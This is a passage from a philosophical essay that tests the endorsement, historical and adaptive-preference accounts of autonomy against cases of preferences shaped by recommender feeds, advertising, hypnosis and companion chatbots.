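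Crisp's appeal to the desire not to be manipulated is less secure. That desire is about how one's wants arise, not about any particular want, so a man who learns that a clever campaign gave him his taste for cola could resent the campaign and still be glad of the taste. He then has two second-order desires that support different answers, and the account so far gives no way to decide which of them settles whether the taste is his. If even slight unwelcome influence disqualifies a want, few adults could call their taste in clothes their own. Aylsworth thinks that Crisp condemns too much, and would ask instead whether the person accepts, or would accept, the process through which a desire developed.

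Richard Lippke raised a deeper difficulty in 1989, arguing that advertisers promote a way of life along with their products and encourage people to accept it uncritically. Someone who has absorbed the idea that buying things will make her happy will approve of wanting them. Her approval is sincere, but it rests on a standard she got from advertisers. Lippke thought that such advertising helps corporations' economic interests dominate people's lives by dulling their scrutiny of the institutions they live under.

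Andrew Sneddon made a related argument in 2001, distinguishing shallow autonomy, which concerns particular choices, from deep autonomy, the capacity to rule oneself. Deep autonomy depends on what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation, in which a person reassesses her whole idea of a good life and not only her individual desires. To do this, she needs to be open to other ways of living and have a rich enough vocabulary to describe them. Sneddon believed that advertising erodes both.

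In 2003 Cunningham objected that Sneddon's standard would count as autonomous only the few people who reflect on life's deepest questions. A committed Catholic has little reason to look for values outside the Church, and on Cunningham's reading Sneddon would have to deny that she is autonomous. Aylsworth reasonably replies in a note that autonomy comes in degrees and may require only the capacity for such reflection, not its constant exercise. On that view, a Catholic who could reconsider her faith but doesn't is still autonomous.

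Lippke and Sneddon's claim that advertising shapes people's idea of a good life is empirical, and philosophical argument can't establish it. An advertisement may sell a drink without changing anyone's idea of a good life. But if Lippke and Sneddon are right about even some people, those people's approval is no longer an independent check on their wants. Arrington's test then works badly for the people for whom it matters most, those whom advertisers have influenced most deeply.

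### Who endorses the endorser?

The view also faces a difficulty that doesn't involve advertisers. Suppose Ana's wish to stop scrolling comes from her mother, who thought all entertainment idle, and Ana resents having her mother's voice in her head. She then has a third-order desire to be rid of her second-order desire. Frankfurt can say that the third-order desire decides the matter, but Ana might have doubts about that one too. If every desire needs the approval of a higher one before it counts as hers, the series never ends.

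One could stop at second-order desires, but Gary Watson asked in "Free Agency" (1975) what would justify stopping there. He pointed out that second-order desires are themselves desires, and that being about other desires doesn't explain why they should have any special relation to the person. This question about their authority would remain even if there were only two levels and so no regress. It matters in cases like Heathwood's example of a woman whose religious upbringing left her averse to innocent pleasures. Her disapproval is of a higher order than her enjoyment, yet the enjoyment looks at least as much her own.

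Frankfurt's original answer was that a person can commit herself *decisively* to a desire, so that no question about higher orders remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it seemed to mean only that one refuses to go further. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his wording had been "terribly obscure" and compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone can always add up a column of figures again, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict among her attitudes, and has no reason to expect any, can make a desire her own by deciding in favour of it.

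The comparison with arithmetic answers the regress fairly well, because people do stop reflecting for good reasons and nobody needs infinitely many attitudes to make up her mind. It does little for the problem of authority. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it, and repeating the calculation is useful only if the method is sound, since a faulty calculator can give the same wrong total every time. Similarly, if a person's standards are at fault, getting the same answer from them repeatedly is no evidence that the answer is hers. A decision also doesn't end a doubt merely by being firm. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the essay, Frankfurt never analyses what such a decision consists in, and in particular doesn't analyse it in terms of desires, so his later theory rests on something that the original hierarchy did not contain.

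In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt revised his account to say that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with it. He defined satisfaction as the absence, in her mental system as a whole, of "any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Because satisfaction is an absence, it isn't a further attitude that needs approval, so the regress cannot start.

The drawback is that satisfaction is easy to achieve. A woman who has given up trying to change, or who is too tired to try, may have no inclination to alter anything. Peeters argues that the notion is too weak to explain identification and conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. The dissertation *Identification and Autonomy* argues more broadly that Frankfurt's idea of identification widens as he develops it until it no longer separates a person's own desires from alien ones. This objection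 is especially strong for engineered stimuli, because a preference for a product that people use contentedly and never think about would pass the test of satisfaction.

Watson himself appealed to values instead of further desires. On his account, a person acts freely when her desires match her judgements about what is worth doing. Ana's wish to stop scrolling has authority because she judges that sleep and her friends matter more than clips, whatever the wish's place in the hierarchy. The woman with the religious upbringing can also ask whether she still believes that pleasure is wrong. If she doesn't, her aversion is only a remnant of her upbringing.

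Watson later conceded, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can freely do what they do not value as best. Someone might be entirely willing to stay up laughing at clips with her sister even though she thinks an early night would be wiser. Michael Bratman tried to avoid making every free act depend on a judgement of value. On his theory, a desire is one's own if one has a policy of treating it as a reason for acting, such as a policy of staying up on Fridays for as long as one wants to. Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that this is a real alternative. If a person can have the policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason, the policy hardly makes the desire hers, and if she can't, the policy seems to amount to a judgement of value.

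For engineered wants, the endorsement view seems most plausible if approval counts only when it expresses what the person thinks is worth doing, or at least what she is willing to defend to herself. Merely not resisting a want isn't enough. This version avoids Watson's objection and still doesn't require a list of good desires, since the judgements are the person's own. But Lippke's problem remains, because someone's judgements about what is worth doing can also come from a company that profits from them.

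### What a recommender can learn

An engineer who accepted the endorsement view would want a feed to follow what its users approve of. Brown argues that current recommenders do the reverse by design. He calls the match between a person's first-order and second-order desires *volitional alignment* and treats it as one dimension of authenticity. Recommenders rely mainly on behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her choices. Someone who sees a man light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another packet.

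The argument shows that such systems fail to track approval. Brown also makes the stronger claim that they frustrate second-order desires. This holds for people who do things they don't approve of, and he cites a field experiment in which most participants set binding limits on their own phone use. For a user who approves of what he watches, the same signals happen to match his approval.

Brown's other dimension of authenticity is self-understanding, and he thinks recommendations can help with that too. Approval depends on self-knowledge, since a person can't endorse a desire she hasn't noticed. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) remarks on how much effort people put into finding out what they are really like. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that if we let an algorithm tell us about our own minds, we stop making them up ourselves. Brown replies that this applies only to someone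 who defers without thinking, and Ellie House thought for herself about what Netflix showed her.

Brown's warning that users can misread their feeds also applies to endorsement. He imagines Farah, a Muslim woman from a conservative family who now considers herself progressive. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must behave like one. This bothers her so much that she limits contact with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Nobody set out to manipulate Farah, and she acts on a desire that she endorses, but her endorsement rests on a mistake about herself. Frankfurt's test gives no grounds for rejecting her new resolve, because it concerns only how her desires fit together, not whether the beliefs behind them are true.

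He proposes making recommenders controllable and explainable. Platforms could ask users what they want to see, let them choose among feeds curated by other organisations, or let them instruct the recommender in conversation. The systems should also tell people why they see particular content. "Users like you" is not an adequate explanation for Farah, who needs to know whether the system matched her to those users by her behaviour or her address.

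Giving users more control faces obstacles, most of which Brown acknowledges. Many users ignore the controls that platforms already provide, and engineers often can't give an intuitive explanation of what a complex model has done. Greater control could also prevent useful surprises, since House would probably never have asked for the programmes that set her thinking. Brown suggests asking users questions that reveal how the system has grouped them, then letting them say whether they want more of the same.

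He also accepts that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. The wording of the questions therefore matters. A platform that asks Ana "Would you like more videos you'll love?" will get a different answer from one that asks how she felt about last night. If the company writes the questions, it can influence the approval it claims to follow. Such controls would still be a clear improvement for Ana, who knows what she would like to change and currently has few ways to tell the system.

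### Why Ben is the hard case

On the endorsement view, Ana's desire to scroll is not her own in the relevant sense, but her wish to be rid of it is. This answers a question that simply adding up her desires left open. Someone who helps her stop is helping her govern herself, even if she complains at midnight.

Chloe's taste for running is hers because she approves of it, judged exercise worth doing before she had any desire for it, and asked for the change. Even the desire not to be manipulated, which Crisp discusses, is only a weak objection here, because she agreed to the influence without knowing its details.

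On the endorsement view, Dev's preference for his chatbot over people is his own if he is glad to have it. If he wishes he wanted human company more, the preference isn't his, or not wholly. His isolation makes no difference on this view, even though it may have affected what he is prepared to approve of.

By this test, Ben's taste for clips is his own, because he approves of it. He isn't a wanton, because he has a view about his desire, and he isn't like the willing addict unless he would be unable to stop if he tried. But both his taste and his approval of it came from the feed.

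Frankfurt would have accepted the verdict. He held that whether someone acts freely does not depend on how he came to identify with the desires that move him. This is consistent, but one can still find it hard to believe, because a company would do better by Frankfurt's test if it changed its users more. A feed that makes people scroll against their better judgement produces users like Ana, whose wants are not their own. If the feed also changes their better judgement, it produces users like Ben, and by Frankfurt's test the company has not affected his autonomy.

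Watson's appeal to values doesn't exclude Ben either, since Ben values his evenings with the feed. Crisp could say that Ben, like most people, wants not to be manipulated, and that he would think differently if he knew what had happened. Perhaps he would, but then the verdict depends on how his preference arose and what he would think of it, rather than on his approval today.

Ben's approval shouldn't be disqualified just because it has the same source as his taste, since the same is true of Hayek's pupils. A good teacher gives children a love of poetry and also the standards by which they come to think poetry worth their time, and most people would call both the pupils' own. If Ben's case is different, it must be because the teacher did something the feed did not, such as giving reasons and letting the pupils argue back.

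## The view that a preference is yours if you could accept how it arose

On the *historical view*, whether a preference is a person's own depends partly on how it arose. The love of poetry that Hayek's pupils learned at school might therefore be their own even if Ben's taste for clips is not his. The best-known argument for the view is a story in the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995).

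### Ann and Beth

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

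Most people who hear the story think that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is not. Yet Beth now has the same values as Ann and approves of them as Ann does, so both would get the same result on Frankfurt's test. If only Ann's devotion is her own, something other than their present attitudes must explain why, and the obvious candidate is how they acquired those attitudes.

One could look for a defect in Beth's present state of mind. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, considers the philosopher David Shoemaker's suggestion that implanted desires aren't a person's own because she can't reflect on them critically and change them. Weimer answers that brainwashers could leave Beth's ability to reflect intact but make the new values so central to her that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom thinks of judging the values themselves. Lippke feared a similar but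 milder effect from advertising.

Frankfurt defended treating such people alike. In a 2002 reply to a critic, he argued that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for what it leads them to do. He reasoned that circumstances nobody controls shape everyone's character. Ann, for example, didn't choose her childhood or schooling.

This is hard to accept when the brainwashing has only just happened. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells a later, more violent version of Mele's story. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who deliberately trained himself to enjoy killing people. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Many people would hold Chuck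 responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers. Whether Sally is responsible is a separate question from whether her new values are her own, but the case still bears on Frankfurt's reply, which was about responsibility.

The reply becomes more plausible as time passes. Gerald Taylor's *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive* (2015) defends the philosopher Sarah Buss's claim that a manipulated person may come to have a new identity, perhaps quite soon, and can then govern herself again. Suppose that ten years later Beth has written books, trained students and made her closest friends in the department. Someone who changed her back overnight without asking would be treating her as the dean did. By then her devotion seems to be her own, at least in the sense that other people ought to respect it.

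But if time alone were enough, a company could make any want its users' own by keeping those users for a few years. Taylor offers a better account of recovery, on which people must use the attitudes the manipulator left alone to assess the implanted ones, and then keep or revise them. A woman who learns that someone tampered with her taste in food can do this fairly easily, because the rest of her values are intact. Beth has far fewer intact values to work with, so it might take her years.

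### Bypassing

On Mele's account, the dean bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, such as the capacity to examine her values critically. *Bypassing* means changing what someone wants without engaging their capacity to assess the change. In Taylor's variant of the story, Ann visits Beth at home one evening and tells her that she isn't realising her full potential. Beth disagrees at first, thinks about it overnight and decides that Ann is right. Another person has again changed Beth's life in a single night, but this time Beth had a claim she could assess and reject.

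Bypassing can happen without a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until, while she sleeps, a strange electromagnetic storm makes the same changes to her brain that manipulators made to Sally's. If Sally's new values aren't her own, Natalie's presumably aren't either.

Some philosophers think the manipulator still matters. They cite Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a single fertilised cell, knowing that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Nobody bypasses Ernie's judgement during his life, and many people still think him less responsible for the act than someone who developed by chance. But philosophers who attribute this to the goddess's control have trouble explaining what is wrong in Natalie's case, where nobody is in control. For products, bypassing seems the more useful idea, because a user's relation to her taste for clips would be the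 same whether a designer planned it or an algorithm produced it by trial and error.

Mele doesn't disown every want that arises by bypassing. As Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, explains his account, a person is under compulsion with respect to an attitude only if four things are true:

1. An outside force produced the attitude without the use of her critical reflection.
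2. She can't get rid of it or weaken it, short of some extraordinary change.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has no other attitudes, and had none earlier, that would support her endorsing it, apart from any that arose by compulsion too.

Beth's case presumably meets all four conditions, but few engineered wants would. Someone who would lose interest in clips after a month without the app can shed the want, so it doesn't count as compelled even if the feed never engaged his judgement. Mele also gives an example of mild manipulation. Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge to snack. He can always resist, but he gives in about one time in twenty. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snacks depends on whether the urges came from the messages or arose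 in the normal way.

Carl's case resembles the effect of a phone notification much more than Beth's does. Mele is probably right about responsibility, but Carl's urges still seem less his own than his resolution does. A theory designed to explain brainwashing explains little about influences this weak.

### Christman's three conditions

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that covers weak influences as well as strong ones, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He agreed that nobody makes herself from nothing and wanted to know when the preferences we find ourselves with deserve the importance that moral and political theories give them. He didn't think it was enough for a person's desires to fit together. Brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she goes on developing her whole life along the lines they laid down, and her life would be perfectly coherent. Christman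 therefore asked what a person would make of the process that gave her a desire. On his account, a desire is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to how it was happening, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and would not have been.
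3. Her reflection on the process is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Not resisting is easier than approving, and the person considers the process as well as the desire. In Killmister's example, a woman has a desire for cheesecake. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants to have that desire, while Christman would ask how she would feel if she learned that a hypnotist had planted it. The hypothetical part of the condition matters because people rarely watch their tastes form. A man may have come to like olives by eating them at a friend's house without ever thinking about it. On this view, the taste is his if he would not have objected to acquiring it that way.

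The condition about inhibited reflection guards against a manipulator who keeps his victims from minding what he does. Killmister lists Christman's examples of inhibiting factors, which include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and lack of a minimal education. If a man doesn't object only because someone has drugged him, we can't tell from his silence whether the desire is his.

Minimal rationality is a low standard. Christman asks that a person's beliefs not plainly contradict each other and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers clips to a film and a film to sleep, she also prefers clips to sleep. Ordinary consumers can meet this standard, as Aylsworth points out, though a brainwashed member of a cult might not and small children probably can't. The ban on self-deception would exclude a gambler who tells himself that he goes to the casino for the music. Christman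 also accepts that people may not easily see their own motives, so someone who needs therapy before she can reflect on hers needs it to be autonomous.

Christman left the decision to the person instead of listing forbidden processes. His reason was that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he could imagine someone who would want her choices formed that way. If she wanted this autonomously, he argued, the process would be part of how she governs herself. The test is therefore quite tolerant, so it permits hypnosis for someone who accepts it.

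One weakness of the 1991 version is that it makes ownership permanent. Weimer takes up Mele's example of Alice, a specialist in addiction who carefully decides to become addicted to heroin to study the experience from the inside. She later finds the experiment more dangerous than she expected and judges that she should end it, but she can no longer get rid of the craving. She didn't resist its development, so by the 1991 conditions it was hers and remains hers. Weimer thinks this is clearly wrong. He adds that the craving would also not be hers if it left her unable to take in the new evidence of danger, even if she could have stopped once she decided to.

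Christman later revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). He asks how a person would regard a desire or other trait if she reflected on it in a variety of conditions, knowing how it arose, and with nothing distorting her reflection. The trait is not autonomous if she would be *alienated* from it, meaning that she would feel constrained by it, firmly want to repudiate it, and be unable to fit it into an acceptable story of her own life. She doesn't need to be able to give it up. A woman may be too deeply attached to the faith in which she grew up to abandon it, but she is still autonomous if reflection wouldn't alienate her from it. Alice is alienated from her craving, so the revised test correctly counts it as not autonomous.

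But the revision makes it harder to say what is wrong with Beth's devotion. Weimer objects that a person's response to the imagined reflection depends on her present state of mind, and Beth's now matches Ann's. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she might be grateful to him. The 1991 version handles her case better, because the old Beth would surely have resisted if she had known what the brainwashers were doing. She had already refused when the dean tried to persuade her. So we apparently have to consult Beth's earlier self to decide her case, even though we have to consult Alice's present self to decide hers.

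### Maya, Ricardo and Samantha

Aylsworth uses Christman's 1991 conditions to separate acceptable from unacceptable manipulation by advertisers, and compares three invented people. Maya gets her news from social media sites designed to keep her reading for as long as possible. They use a detailed psychological profile to show her stories and advertisements that exploit fears she doesn't know she has. She buys things she doesn't need, and although she can give reasons for buying them, her real motive is fear.

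Ricardo tells his favourite news site in a questionnaire that he wants to see a wide range of viewpoints, but he keeps reading the same few partisan outlets. The site knows that he has a strong unconscious desire for sex appeal, so it shows him advertisements that subtly suggest that reading more widely would make him more sexually attractive. The advertisements lead him to read more widely, and he says that he enjoys the content.

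Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who succeeds by working on some unconscious fear or desire.

The philosopher Robert Noggle would condemn what happened to all three, at least if the hypnotist's method resembled the news site's. His theory concerns quasi-beliefs, which prompt desires and actions as beliefs do but are cut off from the rest of what the person believes. She didn't reach a quasi-belief by considering evidence, can't find it by introspection, and wouldn't be willing to assert it to herself. It is *discordant* if it contradicts something she really believes. Ricardo doesn't believe that reading the foreign press makes a man attractive, but a discordant quasi-belief that it does moves him. Maya has a discordant quasi-belief that the products will relieve her fears. Noggle finds desires that arise this way "deeply repugnant" even when they do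 some good, because the information behind them never passes through the person's reason.

Quasi-beliefs would explain how advertising can work on people who would laugh at its message if somebody spelled it out. It is an open question whether advertising often works this way. Cunningham applied Noggle's theory to advertising and concluded that advertisements don't generally create discordant quasi-beliefs. Aylsworth thinks they can.

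Aylsworth believes that Crisp, too, would have to condemn all three cases. This seems unfair to Crisp in Samantha's case, since Crisp objected to influence without a person's knowledge and Samantha asked to be influenced. Aylsworth also notes that Crisp objected to manipulation "for no good reason", so Crisp might not have to condemn Ricardo's case either.

Aylsworth argues that Maya's desires are not her own by Christman's conditions, because she would have resisted if she had seen the sites stoking her fears. Samantha could well accept what the hypnotist did, since she wanted to stop smoking and chose the method. If she does, her new aversion to smoking is her own, and she is arguably more autonomous than when she smoked. Ricardo might be glad that the site found something that worked, or he might reject the manipulation once he understood it, in which case the desire would be alien to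 him. Aylsworth leaves this open because he wants to show only that nonrational influence doesn't always make a desire alien.

He does show that, but Ricardo's case also shows how little a company can infer from a stated goal. Ricardo asked for a range of viewpoints, not for the site to exploit his worries about being attractive, and many men would be humiliated to learn that it had. The site had already sent him a questionnaire and could have added a question about its methods. If it didn't ask because he might refuse, it had some reason to think he would have resisted.

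Aylsworth thinks that most manipulative advertising fails the test, since few people would accept someone else's profit as a good reason for shaping their desires. This may be too sweeping. Many people know that supermarkets put the bakery where shoppers will smell it and don't especially mind, though they might mind a great deal if the shop knew which of them were on a diet.

### Upbringing and instant people

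Killmister objects to Mele's use of bypassing as a test because parents do it all the time. Parents teach children to respect reasons and evidence before the children can weigh any, and by adulthood the attitude is practically impossible to shed. Mele makes an exception for attitudes that a person's other attitudes would lead her to endorse. But an adult who examines her respect for evidence and endorses it is relying on that same respect. Killmister imagines Julie, whose parents taught her very early that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. Julie can now defend this belief well, but she does so with habits of reasoning that her parents also gave her. Mele would apparently have to say that she isn't autonomous when she acts on the belief, which is absurd.

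This objection is weaker against Christman because he asks whether the adult could accept how she came to think as she does, and most adults would be glad that their parents taught them to reason. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers, whose work Taylor discusses, defend the historical view by dividing life into two stages. They build on Joel Feinberg's idea that a child contributes more and more to her own character as she grows, provided someone teaches her the habit of examining it. They accept influence on a young child as far as it helps her become a healthy adult who can govern herself, but they accept influence on an adult only if she starts it or allows it after proper deliberation.

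This view separates cases that a simple ban on bypassing treats alike. Teaching a child to respect evidence helps her to question things later, including what her parents told her. Mele describes parents who frighten a child with graphic accounts of the hell that awaits anyone who questions God, until she can't shake off the belief. Their teaching makes it harder for her to question things later. It seems reasonable to ask whether a feed that a girl starts using at twelve leaves her more or less able to examine her own tastes, even though she may have no settled adult preferences for it to override.

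The philosopher Michael McKenna raises another objection, which Taylor also discusses. Imagine that a god instantly creates a woman who is Ann's psychological twin, with apparent memories but no past. If the god had instead designed an embryo that would grow up to be like Ann, the resulting adult would seem as autonomous as Ann is. It is difficult to see why creating the adult at once should make a difference, so the instant woman is autonomous too. But if Beth after the brainwashing is like the instant woman in the relevant respects, then Beth is also autonomous, and the two philosophers' argument fails.

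Haji and Cuypers deny that Beth is like the instant woman. The dean overrode values that Beth already had and denied her the chance to consider the change, whereas the god overrode nothing because the woman didn't exist before. They treat the instant woman rather like a child, who starts with a set of values and can go on to examine them, although with adult abilities she might need only days or hours to reach the stage that takes a child years. This seems a good answer, but it limits what the historical view can claim. A preference doesn't need a good history to be a person's own, but it can fail to be hers if it has a bad one, in which someone or something overrode her existing judgement.

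### Standards that the influence has shaped

Christman relies on a person's judgement about how her desire arose. If the process that produced the desire also shaped her judgement, she may approve of the process because of its influence on her. Killmister gives the example of Meredith, who decides to have surgery after her older partner tells her that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She might be dismayed to learn that her desire comes from ideas about female beauty that she absorbed from a male-dominated society. But if she has absorbed them thoroughly enough, she may approve of that society.

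Killmister defends Christman against this objection. Someone who has taken in only certain norms can compare them with everything else she believes and values, and if she still accepts them, they have plausibly become hers. If all of someone's beliefs and values come from indoctrination, she has no other self to consult, and insisting that her true preferences lie elsewhere assumes that she had a self before society reached her. Killmister would rather accept that the indoctrinated values are now the person's own. She thinks Christman's conditions are incomplete for another reason. He says that manipulation can spoil reflection but never explains what counts as manipulation, so we don't know what to ask about Meredith.

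The defence works well for most engineered wants because they usually leave much of a person's life unaffected. Ben has a job, and presumably some friends and interests from before he used the feed, and he can ask how two hours of clips fit with those. If the product also supplied his news, companionship and advice, he would have fewer independent standards for judging it, and his acceptance of its influence would be weaker evidence that the preference is his own.

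Gradual influence is a further problem, even for the 1991 version, which handles Beth's case because her change was sudden. Suppose that in January Ben thinks half an hour of clips is plenty for one evening, and that each month the feed raises the amount he considers reasonable by ten minutes. By the following January he is content with two and a half hours. He would not have resisted any single increase, but if someone had shown him at the start where he was heading, he might have deleted the app. Christman's condition doesn't specify whether it applies to each increase or to the whole change.

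Asking whether a person would have accepted the whole change would protect people from drifting, but it would also give their earlier selves too much power. A student who arrives at university planning to be a banker and ends up a happy country vet might also have been horrified if she had seen the result in advance. One could ask instead whether the person, at each stage, had what she needed to notice the direction of the change and object to it. The student knew she was learning about animals and could see her plans changing, whereas Ben had no comparable view of what the feed was doing.

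### Histories that nobody knows

Few people know how their wants arose, and Christman's test doesn't require them to, because it is hypothetical. If a woman has never wondered why she likes clips, her taste for them can still be her own, as long as she would accept its origins if she knew them. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman objects that some accounts of autonomy demand more self-understanding than most people ever reach.

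A drawback of this view is that neither the person nor anyone else may be able to say whether she would accept how her preference arose. People are quick to invent explanations for what they do. Killmister recounts a story from the hypnotist Albert Moll, who told a man under hypnosis that on waking he should wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so and explained that the plant had looked cold, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. The anecdote may not be reliable, but someone who sincerely gives a false account of how his desire arose can't usefully tell us whether he accepts the true one.

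Whether Ben could accept how his preference arose can also depend on how much detail he gets. "The app learned what you like" and "The app tested thousands of ways to stop you closing it" could both be true of one feed, and he might accept the first description but resent the second. Christman asks for an adequate description of the history but doesn't settle how full it must be. For engineered products, a reasonable minimum would be what the system was designed to increase and which of the user's weaknesses it relied on. Companies are much better placed than users to supply this, even if they can't explain every recommendation.

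### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev

Ana's desire to scroll is not her own by either version of Christman's test. She wishes she didn't have it, so she would presumably have resisted its development, and she is alienated from it now. The desire is not her own on the endorsement view either.

Ben's case stays open until he learns how he came to his opinion of the feed. By the 2009 version, his taste is his own if he hears a fair account of this, compares his evenings with the other things he cares about and still thinks them well spent. It isn't his own if he feels duped. By the 1991 version, we would also need to know whether he would have objected while his opinion was forming. Unlike Frankfurt's test, either version gives us a reason to tell him, and his present contentment doesn't settle the matter.

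Chloe's taste for running seems to be her own because she started the process herself, which satisfies Mele as well as Haji and Cuypers. But she could agree to be changed without accepting every method. If the app worked by making her ashamed of her body, she might reject what it did, as Ricardo might. Aylsworth says he would happily let an exercise app manipulate him with reminders about his streak of active days, but that his wish to exercise might come from an unhealthy body image that others had forced on him. Chloe would likewise need to be able to accept how her original wish to exercise arose.

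Dev could probably give an accurate history of his preference for the chatbot. He was lonely, it was there, and it was kind to him. But the company may have kept him talking with tactics he would reject if he knew of them, in which case his preference is at least partly not his own. Even if it used none and Dev accepts everything about how his preference arose, many people would still be uneasy because he had nobody else to talk to.

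## The view that poor options and bad conditions can disqualify a preference

Suppose Dev knows exactly how he came to prefer his chatbot and accepts that history. His lack of options can still seem troubling. Some philosophers hold that a preference loses part of its standing when a person forms it under poor conditions, even if he is content with it. Most of them start from the idea of an adaptive preference, which the social theorist Jon Elster made famous.

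### The fox and the grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from a fable by Aesop, retold by La Fontaine, in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes on a high vine and so decides that they are sour. Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition that the example is slightly inaccurate, because the fox makes a mistake about the grapes. If the fox had gone on believing that they were sweet and simply stopped wanting them, he would have had an adaptive preference without a factual error.

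The fox is a problem for the kind of utilitarianism that ranks policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On this theory, he loses nothing if someone keeps him from the grapes, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he will never have them, and Elster argues that this makes it difficult to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. The theory would also give no reason to choose one policy over another if people's wants adjusted completely to whatever they had, since every policy would then satisfy them equally well.

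Adapting a preference to limited options differs from learning it through experience. Suppose a man in a city flat says that country life is dull. If he has lived in both places, he will probably still think so when offered a cottage. If he formed the opinion because he could never afford to leave, the offer alone may change his mind. A preference that reverses when the missing option becomes available was probably an adjustment to its absence.

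Adaptation also differs from what Elster calls *character planning*, in which someone recognises what she can't have and deliberately trains herself to want what she can. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this. A drive changes the fox's mind "behind his back", without any plan on his part. People who adapt as the fox does tend to run down what they can't get, and do so more than they need to, while planners tend to raise their opinion of what is available. Elster later thought he had been too enthusiastic about planning, because people can't produce some states of mind by aiming at them. For example, an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake.

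### Influence that works only while it stays hidden

It is hard to say what is wrong with a preference change that happens behind someone's back. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers and rejects three answers that Elster's book suggests. One is that adaptation has causes, but character planning has causes too. Another is that adaptation is unconscious, but people rarely make themselves hungry on purpose, and nobody thinks that wanting dinner threatens their autonomy.

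The remaining way to distinguish character planning from adaptation is that a planner's second-order desires shape her other desires, while in adaptation a drive shapes them. Colburn objects with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If that wish leads her to like washing up, a second-order desire has shaped a first-order one, so the change would count as character planning. But her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to how little her society offers an independent-minded woman.

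Colburn proposes that autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself if she would endorse her values on reflection and if nothing undermines the independence of that reflection. *Covert influence* undermines that independence. He calls an influence covert when it can explain a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it.

He borrows an example from Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Afterwards, people in the audience want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. Someone who learns about the frames may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference that she sincerely holds. The fox likewise can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that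 he believes it only because they are out of reach.

This is narrower than saying that people must know where their tastes come from. The man who learned to like olives at a friend's house may never have thought about how he came to like them, but he would still like them if somebody pointed it out.

Donald Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn has found anything wrong with such preferences. He thinks that Colburn's discussion may confuse the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it, and that it overlooks the difference between how a preference began and why it persists. Hidden frames may have started the wish for ice cream, but the taste of ice cream can still be a good reason for it. Bruckner also considers adding the condition that the person would reject the preference if she knew the truth, and he thinks Colburn has some sympathy for it.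 That addition brings Colburn's account very close to Christman's.

Colburn's test applies to some engineered stimuli. If a companion app hints at a secret whenever someone says goodbye, a user who learns that it does this to everybody may stop staying to hear it. But many techniques still work on people who know about them. Ana knows that the feed picks clips to keep her up, and she stays up. Dev can say "I like it because I had nobody to talk to" and go on liking it. His preference doesn't depend on anything hidden, so any fault in it must lie in his circumstances or in what he prefers.

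### Judging the norms and the conditions

Frankfurt's and Christman's tests are neutral about content, so a person could pass them with a desire to be a slave. In 2000 the philosopher Natalie Stoljar argued that neutral tests miss what is wrong with preferences that rest on oppressive norms. She used a sociologist's interviews with women who had taken contraceptive risks although they did not want to become pregnant. Many had weighed the pros and cons. For some, getting contraceptives meant admitting that they planned to have sex, which they thought a respectable woman shouldn't do. Given that belief, taking the risk was a fairly reasonable choice, and women who hold the belief can endorse both the choice and its history. Stoljar concluded that their preferences still weren't autonomous, because the norm behind them was false and oppressive.

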